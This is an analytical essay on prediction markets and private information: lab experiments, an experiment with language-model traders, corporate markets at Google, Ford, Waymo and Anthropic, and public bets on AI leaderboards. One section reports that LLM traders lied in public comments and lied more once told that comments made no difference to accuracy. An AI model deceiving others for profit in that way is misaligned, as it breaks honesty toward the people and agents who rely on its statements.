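In 2006 Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter ran markets based on Plott and Sunder's design and paid some of the traders extra for a high price. These manipulators bid too much, but the other traders adjusted the prices at which they were willing to deal, and prices did not become less accurate.

Some economists cite the experiment's markets without manipulators as a successful replication of Plott and Sunder, but *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information* counts the study among those with substantial mispricing. If those prices were already poor, the finding that manipulators made them no worse is less reassuring. To adjust for manipulation, the other traders also need some idea of which way the manipulators are pushing prices, and on an anonymous exchange they may have none.

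Later experiments found more harm. Veiga and Vorsatz (2008), in *Aggregation and Dissemination of Information in Experimental Asset Markets*, added a robot manipulator to a laboratory market and found lower payoffs when it took part. According to the literature review in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi pushed prices at random in 817 real prediction markets and could still detect the effect 60 days later. Many contracts on a model launch are open for less time than that.

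Manipulators can worsen decisions even if the price stays informative. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, studied managers who chose a policy after looking at a market. When manipulators were present, managers made too little use of the information in the price. They also chose worse policies when they suspected manipulation that wasn't happening. An AI developer that wants its safety staff to act on an internal market therefore has to convince them that nobody is rigging it, as well as make it accurate.

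### Language models as traders

The largest of these experiments used language models as traders instead of people. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), the economist Spyros Galanis ran 4,076 prediction markets with three traders each. Each market's contract depended on three yes-or-no facts, each equally likely to be true or false. A logarithmic market maker set the price. The traders took one to three turns each, and the software showed them how far each possible purchase would move the price.

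All the contracts were separable, so the theory predicts that rational traders will drive the price to the right answer in every setting. Galanis varied how much each trader has to infer from the others:

| Setting | What each trader sees | The contract pays if | Correct price | Right in January (four strongest teams) | Right in April (newer models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | One fact | At least two facts are true | $1 | 66.0% | 80.6% |
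| Medium | One fact | All three are true | $0 | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | One fact | All three are true | $1 | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very hard | Two facts | Exactly two are true | $0 | 22.2% | 16.7% |

"Right" means the final price was within 10 cents of the correct price. The April teams used GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

In the easy setting, the first trader sees that one fact is true and moves the price to 75 cents. The second trader, who sees that another fact is true, only has to infer the first one from the price before moving the price to a dollar.

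In the very hard setting, each trader sees more and has more to work out. In one example, facts A, B and C are all true. The first trader sees B and C but not A, and sets the price at 50 cents. The others can infer that B and C aren't both false, because if they were, the first trader would have moved the price to zero. The second trader sees A and C, and also leaves the price at 50 cents. If C were false, the second trader would have known the answer and moved the price to zero or a dollar. So the third trader, who sees that A and B are true, can conclude that C is also true and that the contract pays nothing.

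Here the third trader has to learn from a price that did not move, much as outsiders have to learn from a score that a developer did not publish. The models rarely did this. In April, two thirds of the very hard markets ended near 50 cents. The stronger models were confidently wrong in about 10% of these markets, compared with 30% for all the January teams together, but they gave the right answer no more often. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all since announced newer models, which may not fail in the same way.

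Galanis tested only one pattern of true and false facts per setting, which makes some of the results hard to interpret. The weakest models' prices drifted towards 75 cents in both the hard and very hard markets. That looks like partial success in the hard market, where the contract paid, and like failure in the very hard market, where it didn't. A general inclination to buy "yes" would produce the same prices.

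The choice of average also matters a great deal. Over the 1,772 markets of the first wave, the median squared error was only 0.007, so the typical market was close to the truth. But the mean squared error, which is the Brier score, was 0.27, slightly worse than the 0.25 that a constant price of 0.50 would have scored. The mean was this high because a minority of markets were completely wrong, even though the three traders together always had enough information to know the answer. With the April models, the Brier score fell to 0.15.

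Teams of models that did better on general capability tests had fewer of these disasters, but their typical market was no more accurate. Stronger models also earned more, but they earned less against strong opponents. Private information was not enough to make money when others misread the trades. In the first wave, traders started with £1,000 and lost about £46 on average, and only those who traded third made an average profit.

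### Traders who may disclose what they know

The same experiment comes close to combining voluntary disclosure with a market. In half of its settings, the models could post public comments alongside their trades, so each could reveal its private facts, keep quiet or lie. Comments did not improve accuracy. The models' private notes averaged about 84 words and their public comments about 40. A second wave of models withheld and lied more after Galanis told them how earlier markets had gone, including that comments had made no difference to accuracy.

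The language models weren't very good at choosing when to be open. A trader with no turns left can reveal everything without losing money. Markets could last three, six or nine rounds, and the models became more open in rounds 3, 6 and 9 even when they knew that the market would run for nine. Another language model judged which comments were honest, so the counts may contain errors.

These comments differ from an AI developer's announcements in two ways. Nobody could verify the comments, whereas an outside body can confirm a score that a developer publishes on ARC-AGI-3. And the models' only goal was trading profit, while a developer mostly cares about what customers and investors think. A closer test would give one participant a verifiable score, let them choose whether to publish it, and pay them according to the public's estimate of it. Only some of the traders would know the score. The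 experimenter could then measure separately how much information reaches the price through the participant's silence and through the informed trades.

### From short sessions to AI evaluations

Laboratory markets are good at isolating causes. Plott and Sunder held the traders' clues constant, changed the contracts and found that the price stopped tracking the truth. Studies of Kalshi or Polymarket cannot do this, because every AI launch is different and researchers do not know what the traders have seen.

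In several ways the laboratory is also a kinder place for a price than a market on AI evaluations:

- Plott and Sunder announced how many traders had information and what kind it was. Traders on a public exchange know neither.
- Their clues always bore directly on the security. An employee's private score may come from a different harness than the one that settles the contract.
- Their students faced the same situation again and again and learned the answer each time. A contract on a particular model's first official score settles once.

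If prices fail under these conditions, there is little reason to expect them to do better in a market on an obscure benchmark with a few hundred traders. But a session with twelve students lacks some advantages that a real market can have, such as professionals who can put in more money when a price looks wrong and traders who have spent years following the companies. Students also risk only a few dollars and are free to use their clues, while an employee who trades on a test result may make thousands of dollars and lose a job.

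## Prediction markets inside companies, including AI laboratories

Charles Plott took his laboratory markets into a company in 1996, when Caltech and Hewlett-Packard (HP) began a joint project on sales forecasting. Knowledge about big customers, prices and rivals was scattered among HP's staff, and unlike an experimenter in a laboratory, nobody could list who knew what. *Information Aggregation Mechanisms* (Chen and Plott, 2002) describes twelve forecasts that small groups of employees made by trading over three years.

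One forecast covered the staff's profit-sharing bonus, and the others covered product sales, mostly for a month three months ahead. The organisers divided the possible sales figures into about ten ranges and offered a separate contract on each, worth $1 if sales fell in that range. They avoided using a single security because that design had often failed in Plott's experiments with Sunder. They picked traders from different parts of the business and gave each some cash and contracts so that nobody risked their own money. They opened the market at lunchtime and in the evening for a week.

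Chen and Plott report that the markets did better than HP's traditional methods, though the comparison covers only twelve forecasts. HP's official forecasts came out after each market closed, and anecdotes suggest that the forecasters sometimes used the market as an input. If they did, the comparison probably understates how much the market added.

A later field test at Intel gave a more modest result. According to *A Parimutuel-like Mechanism from Information Aggregation*, a betting system there beat the official sales forecast 59% of the time. Cowgill and Zitzewitz, who studied several companies' markets, counted 46 combinations of product and period at Intel. If the 59% refers to those, the betting system beat the official forecast in 27 of 46 cases, and a result at least that good would occur by chance about 15% of the time.

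### Google, Ford and a third company

*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) uses trading records from Google, Ford and Koch Industries. The version published in 2015 does not name Koch. Both researchers had worked at companies they studied. Cowgill helped create Google's market while he worked there, and Zitzewitz had worked at both Google and Ford.

Ford provides the best test because it also employed experts to make the same forecasts. For 13 weeks, staff from marketing, engineering and vehicle design traded securities that paid in proportion to the weekly sales of six models. The market's mean squared error was 25% lower than the experts', which makes its typical error about 13% smaller. If the two methods were equally good, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in ten (p = 0.104). The market probably helped, but 78 forecasts are too few to be sure.

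Google's market, called Prophit, opened to all employees in 2005. It covered more than 60% of the company's quarterly goals, such as how many users Gmail would have by the end of June. For goals like that, an expert divided the possible results into five ranges that seemed equally likely. Prices from the first 24 hours of trading were more accurate than the expert's implied 20% for each range. Koch's market passed a similar test. These tests were easier to pass than Ford's, because a trader with even a slight hint about which range was more likely could improve on 20%.

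None of these markets concerned a result that some traders had already seen. They are therefore better evidence about contracts on future scores and release dates than about contracts on a score that a developer has measured but not published.

### Optimism, and who corrects it

Traders at Google overpriced outcomes that were good for the company. Ford's staff did the same in a market on new car features, such as an in-car vacuum cleaner. Each contract in that market paid out if enough people in a focus group wanted the feature. Prices in Google's markets and Ford's sales markets also overreacted to news.

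At Google the optimism faded, and by the end of the data Cowgill and Zitzewitz could no longer detect it. They say it faded because traders bet against it more often as they gained experience, and because those who lost money traded less, which left the market to better forecasters. Ford closed its features market too early to tell whether the same would have happened there.

An earlier paper on the same Google market, *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008), helps to explain the optimism. It found that new employees tended to take the optimistic side, and that the bias was stronger on days when Google's shares were rising. If an AI developer were hiring quickly while its valuation kept climbing, and its staff traded contracts on whether a new model will stay below a risk threshold, the price of the reassuring outcome would probably start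 too high. A contract on one model's test may also close before experienced traders have corrected the price.

Dan Schwarz launched Google's second prediction market, Gleangen, in 2020, nine years after the first had closed. In *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*, he reports finding the same optimistic bias there.

Google's records show that members of a project's team and their friends made about 10% of the trades in markets on that project. They were more optimistic than other traders, and their trades were neither systematically profitable nor unprofitable. The traders who made money were software engineers at headquarters who had been at Google for longer. They probably heard a good deal about other teams' projects and had less reason to hope for a particular outcome.

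This fits poorly with the idea that a price becomes accurate once the best-informed people can trade. Hope can bias team members' forecasts of their own deadlines, which may have cancelled out the advantage of their inside knowledge. Hope is much less likely to bias someone who has read a finished test report, so an AI developer's evaluation team should trade more accurately on results it has already seen than Google's project teams did on their deadlines.

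### Colleagues who bet alike

In Google's first market, Cowgill and colleagues found strong correlations between the trades of people who sat within a few feet of each other.

Suppose 100 employees each estimate a model's benchmark score, with a typical error of 10 points. If their errors are independent, the average of all 100 estimates has a typical error of 1 point. If the employees instead talk to each other in groups of five, and errors within each group have a correlation of 0.5 as a result, the variance of the average triples. Its typical error rises to 1.7 points, about the same as for an average of 33 independent estimates.

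Weak correlation across a whole company does more damage. If any two employees' errors have a correlation of just 0.1, perhaps because everyone read the same memo, the average has a typical error of 3.3 points, and 100 people are worth only nine. The general formula for *n* people with correlation *ρ* is

equivalent number of independent people = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

which can never exceed 1/*ρ*, however many people join. A market price is more complicated than an average, but more traders can't remove an error that they all share.

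Neighbours who bet alike may be sharing accurate information, so their similar bets don't necessarily make the market worse. They do distort the price when traders elsewhere treat each bet as separate evidence. At an AI developer, five members of an evaluation team might buy after looking at the same test run, and if colleagues count those purchases as five pieces of evidence and follow them, the price will overshoot. HP's approach of choosing traders from different parts of the business is a sensible precaution, though it takes more effort than opening the market to everyone.

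### Safety metrics at Waymo

The closest precedent for a market on AI safety evaluations comes from Waymo, the self-driving car company that grew out of Google. Schwarz worked there before he built Gleangen. Waymo measured safety with data from real driving, simulated driving and statistical models. Its divisions had access to different parts of the data and defined the measurements differently. Schwarz was working on a measure of collision risk during a particular manoeuvre and found that engineers disagreed widely about which projects would improve it.

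Schwarz built a prototype market at Waymo in which employees forecast his team's safety metrics, then showed the forecasts to every senior manager who would meet him. One vice-president said the forecasts would help divisions share the metrics, but then objected that his division was trying to restrict that information. Waymo had become stricter about access after accusing a former engineer in 2017 of taking trade secrets to Uber. Schwarz found no manager willing to support the market and moved back to Google within a year of joining Waymo.

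The episode provides little evidence about accuracy because Schwarz gives no figures for how the forecasts turned out. But it shows that a company can want a better forecast of a safety result and still reject the market that would produce it. Prophit was easier to start because any Google employee could look up most of the numbers it forecast. Even so, Google left out some goals because too few employees could know about them. An AI developer's unpublished evaluation results seem more like Waymo's safety data than like Gmail's user numbers.

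### Google's language-model contest

By late 2022, about 15,000 Google employees, or 8% of the workforce, had placed a bet on Gleangen. That year Schwarz and the leaders of the teams behind LaMDA, Google's language model at the time, set up a contest with prizes. Employees forecast technical milestones, such as the number of parameters in the next LaMDA model, and whether Google would build language models into products such as Gmail.

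Six months into the contest, OpenAI released ChatGPT and Google's executives rushed to respond. According to Schwarz, employees who worked on language models or used LaMDA internally were much less surprised than management. He concluded that the contest's questions had been about the wrong company. Executives would have wanted to know how large the next GPT model would be and when Microsoft would put a language model into Outlook.

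He concludes that companies should start with questions about competitors, because forecasts of a rival's progress won't embarrass managers and reveal few of the company's own secrets. That seems right as advice on getting a market accepted, but it gives up most of the private information that makes an internal market attractive. Google's engineers could judge better than most people what OpenAI was likely to achieve, but they hadn't seen its unpublished test results.

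The contest's own questions had the opposite weakness. People designing the next LaMDA model could know its size, or even choose it, so an accurate price might have served mostly to inform other employees of a decision the designers had already made.

### What is public about Anthropic's market

Anthropic has an internal market too. Schwarz reports that Keri Warr, a member of its technical staff, announced it at a forecasting conference in summer 2024 and said it had a "focus on decision-makers". Kubinec's newsletter *Prediction markets*, from the end of 2025, repeats a report by The Information that staff at Google and Anthropic bet play money on questions such as when a team will finish a project.

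Neither account says whether Anthropic's staff can bet on evaluation results, how many of them trade, or how accurate the prices have been. The market therefore shows little more than that an AI developer considers the idea worth trying.

The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing dangerous capabilities, called for informal forecasts of whether further training would improve a model's test results before the next full round of testing. The company could run a prediction market on the same question, then use the results of that round to check whether the market price was more accurate than the evaluators' forecasts.

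### Staff who fear betting against their own team

Trading can be risky for employees because it may reveal what they believe. An employee who expects a model to fail its safety test may not want colleagues or managers to know. If such employees don't trade, the market price will overstate the model's chance of passing. HP hid traders' names but gave each trader a visible number that stayed the same throughout a market, so anyone who guessed whose number it was could follow all of that person's trades in that market.

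Cummings, Pennock and Wortman Vaughan (2016), in *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets*, looked for something stronger, starting with a one-off bet. Each employee gives an organiser a probability and a stake. Once the outcome is known, each report gets a score, which can be 1 minus the squared error. In the ordinary version of the bet,

profit = stake × (own score − average score)

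where larger stakes count for more in the average. The winners' profits equal the losers' losses, so the organiser never pays anything. But if everyone except one person compares results, they can calculate what that person won, and from that what the person must have reported.

In the private version, the organiser replaces every score in the average with a random draw that can be high or low. A better score makes a high draw more likely. The design satisfies differential privacy, which means that changing one person's report can multiply the probability of anything the others see by at most e^*ε*. A smaller *ε* means more privacy. With *ε* = 1, the limit is about 2.7.

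If a model fails its test, an employee who had put the chance of a pass at 10% gets a high draw 73% of the time. The same employee would have got one 36% of the time with a loyal report of 90%. A colleague who thought the two reports equally likely and saw a high draw could raise the probability of the disloyal 10% report only from 50% to 67%. In practice, colleagues can learn only the average of everyone's draws, which is less informative.

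The protection reduces the reward for accuracy, by 37% when *ε* = 1, and makes profits depend more on luck. If 25 people stake $10 each, the random draws typically shift everyone's profit by about $1.33, while a forecaster who scores 0.99 in a group that averages 0.75 can expect to win only $1.52. With 100 people, the shift falls to about 67 cents. The organiser now breaks even only on average.

The design hides reports but not stakes, so a very large stake may still attract attention. The organiser also sees everything that is hidden from other bettors, so the design offers little reassurance to someone who fears management if management controls the organiser. Each person's winnings still depend on their own report, so a public leaderboard like Google's would partly reveal what people reported.

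### Why a running price is harder to protect

An automated market maker changes the price after every trade according to a known formula, so anyone who records the prices can work out the size of each trade. If the price drops just after the evaluation team's weekly meeting, colleagues may guess who sold.

The market maker could add random noise to the price, but traders would then profit from the noise. If the price should be 60 cents and noise moves it to 55 and later to 65, somebody who knows nothing about the model can buy at 55 and sell at 65, and the sponsor pays the 10-cent gain. Cummings and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions, a sponsor who wants to limit this loss must let the privacy guarantee weaken as people trade. The factor e^*ε* has to grow faster than the number of trades, so the guarantee soon becomes very weak in a busy market.

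*Bounded-Loss Private Prediction Markets* (Frongillo and Waggoner, 2017) describes a market that avoids this result by charging a fee on each trade. Each trade is limited to one contract. After every trade, the market maker secretly buys or sells a random number of contracts, and it reverses its older random trades on a fixed schedule so that the noise doesn't keep accumulating. After the eighth trade, for example, it reverses the random trades that followed the fourth, sixth and seventh. The fee covers what traders could expect to gain by betting against the noise.

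The published price is less accurate because it can differ from the true price by up to some tolerance, and because people are guaranteed a reason to trade only if their estimate differs from the published price by more than twice that tolerance. If the tolerance is 5 cents, an employee who believes the probability is 60% may have no reason to correct a published price of 52 cents.

The design also needs a very large market, because one trade has to be small compared with the noise. The formulas in the paper show how large. In this example the market starts at 50 cents and uses the logarithmic rule described earlier, *ε* is 1, and the price must stay within the 5-cent tolerance throughout with 95% probability:

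| Most trades allowed | Sponsor's maximum loss | True price if every trade is a purchase |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $2,080 | $0.58 |
| 10,000 | $3,540 | $0.88 |
| 100,000 | $5,070 | $1.00 |

With 1,000 trades, the market is affordable but close to useless, because the price would rise by only 8 cents even if every trader knew that the model had passed and bought a contract. In the earlier example without privacy protection, one insider moved the price from 50 to 90 cents with about 220 contracts. These figures come from a mathematical guarantee, so a real market might need less noise. Still, few internal markets on one model's test would attract 10,000 trades.

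Frongillo and Waggoner also handle markets where the number of traders isn't known in advance. They run the market in stages, each four times as large as the last, and use the fees from a completed stage to cover possible losses in the next. This caps the sponsor's loss however long trading lasts, but it doesn't help a small market. The privacy guarantee applies to a single trade, so an employee who makes twenty trades gets much weaker protection.

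For a developer with a few hundred interested employees, the one-off bet therefore looks more practical than a continuous private market. The bet produces no price for traders to learn from, but it could give staff a safer way to report bad news.

### Managers who would rather not have a number

Some managers value being able to say after a failure that nobody could have foreseen it, and a market price makes that harder. At Siemens, prices in an internal market indicated that a software project would miss its deadline while the company's planning tools still showed that the deadline could be met. A similar price at an AI developer, such as one implying a 70% chance that the next model crosses a risk threshold, would leave a record that the staff had warned management.

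In their 2021 review, *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting*, Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland give this kind of threat to managers as one reason why so few companies keep their markets, though they are much more confident that companies abandon them than about why. HP's market seems to have ended with the Caltech project, and Google's first one faded after its main advocates left. The reviewers argue that academic papers overstate the benefits, and they advise most companies not to start an internal market.

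Cost may explain much of it. Yagudin and colleagues estimated that Google's staff spent about $1.5 million worth of working time on trading, with a range from $50,000 to $15 million. Better forecasts justify that cost only if they change some decisions. When Schwarz offered Gleangen to the people who forecast Google's demand for data centres, most managers agreed that it would improve accuracy, but their own success depended more on forecasts that hundreds of colleagues could understand and adjust.

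The best counterexample also comes from Google. The company had failed for six consecutive quarters to hire a senior executive for an important new project, and traders on Prophit gave the goal a very low chance. At a company-wide meeting, an executive joked that he was shocked by the "lack of brown-nosing". Management then changed its plans and made the hire in the following quarter. The low price seems to have led managers to act, though one case isn't enough to show that markets usually improve decisions.

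A prediction market's accuracy is hard to judge once managers act on its forecasts. If a low price on a model passing a safety test leads the developer to delay the test and fix the model, the model may pass. If it does, the forecast will look wrong in the records even though it led to the fix.

### When an accurate price gives the result away

The Waymo vice-president's objection is harder to answer than the other two. Suppose a contract on whether a model passes a confidential test has traded at 50 cents for weeks and jumps to 95 cents on the evening after the test. Every employee who can see the price now has a good idea of the result. Some could pass it on or bet on it at an outside exchange.

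Privacy-protecting market designs hide which employee knew that the model had passed, but they are also meant to keep the price accurate, and an accurate price reveals the result.

A developer can limit trading to people who already have access to the test data. Ford similarly restricted its markets to departments with relevant expertise. The price then leaks less information, but it also reflects the views of fewer people, most of whom may already have seen the same report. Cowgill and Zitzewitz add that biased traders have more influence in a small market, because fewer colleagues can bet against them.

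Thin trading is easier to fix inside a company than outside, because the employer can fund a market maker and accept the loss, as Yagudin and colleagues point out. Even if only the three people who know the result trade, the employer still gets the information it paid for.

A company can also let many employees trade but show the price only to a few executives. That keeps the result from spreading, but traders can no longer learn from each other's bets. If several employees each knew part of the answer, they would have to report their parts separately, and someone else would have to combine them.

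## Public markets and surveys on AI benchmark scores

Monthly contracts on the "best AI model" provide the public exchanges' fullest record of prices for AI evaluation results. Polymarket takes bets on which company will own the top model on Arena's text leaderboard at the end of the month, and Kalshi takes bets on which model will be top.

### What "best AI model" means in these contracts

Both exchanges use Arena's scores without "style control", a setting that adjusts for formatting because voters tend to prefer longer answers with more bullet points. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) gives the other rules for December 2026:

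| | Polymarket | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| What a contract covers | A company, whichever of its models leads | One named model |
| When the exchange checks | Noon Eastern time on the last day | 10 a.m. Eastern time on the last day |
| Which column it reads | Rank | Rank (UB), which allows for the margin of error |
| Tie-breaks, in order | Arena score with hidden decimals, then company name | Arena score, then number of votes, then earlier release |

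Polymarket's rules have changed during the year. In February 2026 it used the Arena score and broke ties alphabetically by company name, according to Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model end of February?*, a tracker's copy of the event. Under that rule, Anthropic would have beaten Google in a tie.

Reading different columns seems unlikely to make the exchanges pick different winners, although an earlier guide, DeFi Rate's *Predictions on Best AI Model for April* (2026), warns that it could. Arena treats models as tied when the difference between their scores is within the margin of error, so the model with the highest score is always at least tied for first place, and Kalshi's tie-break then selects it. A change of leader between 10 a.m. and noon is a more realistic risk.

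Ties matter more for another Kalshi contract, which pays if a company leads on any day before a given date. Under the terms in Kalshi's *TOPAI*, a company doesn't qualify if its leading model is tied with another. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese report on the rankings, describes Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (1,526) and Gemini 4 Argon (1,522) as tied for first in the week to 15 November 2026. Read literally, the terms would have disqualified Google that week because its own models were tied.

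No OpenAI model was in the top ten that week, although GPT-6 Astra had scored close to the maximum on FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3. Newer models didn't always rank higher. Claude Opus 4.6, from February, was sixth, while the later Opus 4.8 was 27th. Schwarz fairly argues in Asterisk that these contracts are of little use to anyone choosing a model, because Arena counts votes instead of scoring objective tasks. They are still useful for studying private information, because a developer that has tested a model privately on Arena knows something very close to the result that determines the contract's payout.

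### October 2026, when Google won and every listed model lost

In October 2026 Polymarket paid out on Google, and all three models Kalshi had listed lost. Both results can be correct, because the leader could have been a Google model that Kalshi hadn't listed, most likely Argon. Kalshi opens each month's market on the first of the month. Google announced Argon on 1 October, Japanese time, with selected experts and testers getting access first, according to ASCII.jp's *Gemini、ついに覚醒か グーグル「Gemini 4 Argon」AstraやOpus 5.5超えるベンチマークも*. By mid-November Argon had more than 20,000 votes, about five times as many as Carbon had in its first week, so it had probably been on the leaderboard for some time.

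The same thing happened in July and September, when Anthropic won on Polymarket and every model listed on Kalshi lost. So a trader can't work out Anthropic's chances by adding up the prices of the listed Claude models.

Private knowledge of an unannounced model should still show up in the difference between the two exchanges' prices. Suppose Kalshi lists two Claude models at 30 and 25 cents while Polymarket prices Anthropic at 75 cents. If both sets of prices are sensible, traders see a 20% chance that a Claude model missing from Kalshi's list will win, perhaps one that Anthropic hasn't announced. An employee who knew that such a model was coming and would lead could buy Anthropic on Polymarket and sell the older Claude models on Kalshi. Fees, stale quotes and the different groups of traders would blur the signal.

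Contracts on named models are also more exposed to random error in the votes than contracts on companies. In mid-November, Carbon's score had a margin of error of 10 points and Argon's a margin of 5. If these are 95% margins and the errors are independent, Carbon's four-point lead over Argon meant only about a 76% chance that it was the stronger model. A bet on Google didn't depend on which of the two led. Even Argon was 11 points ahead of the best model from another company, Meta's Muse Wonder, and by the same calculation this lead had a 99.7% chance of being real.

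A new release can still change the outcome of a bet on a company, and scores can move by more than their margins of error. By 24 November Carbon had 1,539 points, 13 more than nine days earlier, though the two figures may come from different style settings. At that point Polymarket priced Google's chance of winning November at 97.25%.

### Winners and trading volumes

DeFi Rate is a betting affiliate that advertises sign-up offers for both exchanges. It takes these figures from the exchanges' data feeds:

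| Month | Polymarket winner | Polymarket volume ($ million) | Kalshi winner | Kalshi volume ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Google | 7.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.29 |
| September 2025 | Google | 2.9 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.09 |
| October 2025 | Google | 4.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.28 |
| November 2025 | Google | 7.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.81 |
| December 2025 | Google | 36.3 | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.47 |
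| January 2026 | Google | 29.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 1.54 |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | 22.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.23 |
| March 2026 | Anthropic | 16.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 Thinking | 0.56 |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | 21.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 Thinking | 1.41 |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | 11.9 | Claude Opus 4.6 Thinking | 0.90 |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | 22.3 | Claude Opus 4.6 Thinking | 0.06 |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | 8.2 | No listed model | 1.69 |
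| August 2026 | Anthropic | 3.3 | Claude Opus 5 Max | 0.16 |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | 4.2 | No listed model | 0.25 |
| October 2026 | Google | 4.2 | No listed model | 0.10 |

Accrue's copy of the February event confirms that Anthropic won and that total volume was about $22.5 million. For the contract on Anthropic alone, Accrue gives $3.8 million, but Struct's *Will Anthropic have the best AI model at the end of February* gives $6 million, from 10,144 traders. DeFi Rate's earlier guide gives two totals for Polymarket's March event, $10.4 million and $16.2 million. The volumes in the table are therefore best treated as approximate.

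The volume figures also overstate how much information the trading contained. DeFi Rate counts each Kalshi contract at its face value of $1, so a contract bought for two cents adds a full dollar to the volume. In Polymarket's February event, about 39% of the volume was in contracts on seven companies that never looked likely to win, including Meituan, Baidu and Mistral. The last 25 trades that Struct lists in the Anthropic contract were all at 99.9 cents, when the result was almost certain.

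The table totals about $202 million on Polymarket and $12 million on Kalshi over the 15 months. Schwarz's count for markets on the top AI developer is far lower, at $25 million, possibly because he discarded many markets before counting. Interest has faded by either measure, with Polymarket's monthly volume falling almost 90% between December 2025 and October 2026.

### Last month's winner as a forecast

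A trader who knew nothing about AI could have predicted each month that the previous month's winner would win again. That rule was right in 12 of the 14 month-to-month steps in the table, failing only in February and October 2026. A forecaster who gave the previous winner an 86% chance every month, a figure known only in hindsight, would have had a Brier score of 0.12. A public market can therefore look accurate even if outsiders could learn just as much from last month's result.

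Prices at the start of a month can be less accurate than the rule. Polymarket opened March 2026 with Anthropic at 54%, Google at 24% and OpenAI at 12%, and Anthropic won. The squared error on Anthropic was 0.21, against 0.02 for the forecaster who gave it 86%. The traders may still have been reasonable, since Google's newest model was only four points behind on Arena and OpenAI was about to release another model.

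Prices for the favorite were higher later in the month. DeFi Rate's guide puts Anthropic at 93.5% by mid-April, and a side listing in Struct's *Will xAI have the third best AI model* shows it at 91% in mid-June. Anthropic won both months, but the rule also predicted both winners correctly.

The rule works much less well for named models. In the table, the same model wins again in only 7 of the 14 steps. Private information can therefore add more on Kalshi, but there is also much less money there to attract traders who have it.

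In April, traders may have been right about Anthropic partly for the wrong reason. DeFi Rate attributes the rise in Anthropic's price to the release of Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April, but the model that led at the end of the month was the "thinking" version of Opus 4.6, which reasons at length before it answers. Traders had also misjudged Opus 4.6 in February, when they favoured the thinking version, at 73% on 17 February (Octagon AI, 2026), but the ordinary version won.

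### Prices before the lead changed

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, and the model led Arena by the next day. If many people who had seen the model's private results had bet on them, Anthropic's price should have risen before the release.

The daily record doesn't show that. Octagon AI records Kalshi's prices, though its commentary appears to be machine-written and its explanations are unreliable. The contract on whether Anthropic would lead at any time in 2026 stood at 43 cents before it jumped to 85 cents on 6 February. Kalshi settled it as a win the following day. Days before Anthropic took the lead, traders had therefore given it a less than even chance of doing so at any point in the next almost eleven months. A daily price could still miss a rise in the last few hours before the launch.

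Accrue's *Will Anthropic have the best AI model at the end of February* lists an account that bought Anthropic at an average of 4.4 cents in Polymarket's monthly contract. The number at the end of the account's default name looks like a creation time early on 5 February. If it is, Anthropic still sold for about four cents on the day of the launch. By 9 February its price was 68%, with Google at 21% and OpenAI at 6%, according to PredictStreet's *Anthropic's 'Coup'* (2026).

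In February the market did better than simply picking last month's winner, apparently because traders reacted quickly to a public launch. That is useful to someone who doesn't follow AI news, but not to an outsider trying to infer a result the developer hasn't published.

In Kalshi's market on the best AI in February, Gemini rose from 12% on 11 February to 36% by the 19th, then fell back to 12% that same day, according to Octagon AI. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro on the 19th in an attempt to regain the lead, but it ended up about four points behind Opus 4.6. The simplest explanation is that traders expected a new model and overestimated its score. Anyone at Google who had seen a disappointing private score could have profited by selling at 36 cents, but any such selling wasn't enough to stop the rise.

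A price can also rise before a launch without any leak. Hindustan Times' *Gamblers Now Bet on AI Models Like Racehorses* (2025) describes a Harvard student who searches the source files of Google's apps and its public code for signs of a new model. Insiders may also cause such a rise. Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* reports that some people suspected insider trading when four accounts made over $13,000 betting on the release date of GPT-5.2.

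Traders have also misjudged information that anyone could check. In August 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5, Polymarket's price for OpenAI reached 73%, but Google won that month's market. According to the Hindustan Times, people were misreading the leaderboard. A day trader noticed, bought Gemini on Kalshi at around 40 cents and sold at 87 cents within hours. Style control is a likely source of the confusion, since the leader can depend on whether the setting is on. This failure is more troubling than missing undisclosed information, because traders only had to read the contract and check the right version of a public page.

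The October change is harder to interpret. Google announced Argon a month before settlement, so a high price for Google in October could reflect that announcement. An earlier rise, in September, would be more informative, and it might be visible because Polymarket often lists later months in advance. In mid-August, traders don't seem to have expected much from Google. Lance!'s *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (2026), from a Brazilian sports outlet, shows Kalshi's odds for the best AI at the end of the year as 66.2% for Claude, 14.5% for ChatGPT and 9.4% for Grok. Gemini wasn't among the three leading candidates shown, but by 24 November Google had the top three models on Arena. The August odds are too early to show whether anyone later traded on Argon's private results.

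### Contracts on exact scores and other thin markets

A contract on an exact score would better test whether prices reflect private results, because it doesn't depend on what rivals release. But such contracts attract little money. In April 2026, a Kalshi contract on whether any model would reach an Arena score of 1,550 before July had about $77,000 in volume. When the leading model had 1,506 points, traders put the chance of reaching 1,550 at 46% and the chance of reaching 1,575 at 30%.

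No model seems to have come close. A version of Opus 4.6 still led at the end of June, and the leader in late November had only 1,539. The prices implied that a model that reached 1,550 had about a two-in-three chance of reaching 1,575. Traders may have expected either one large improvement or none, but with so little money at stake, they could just as easily have set the prices carelessly.

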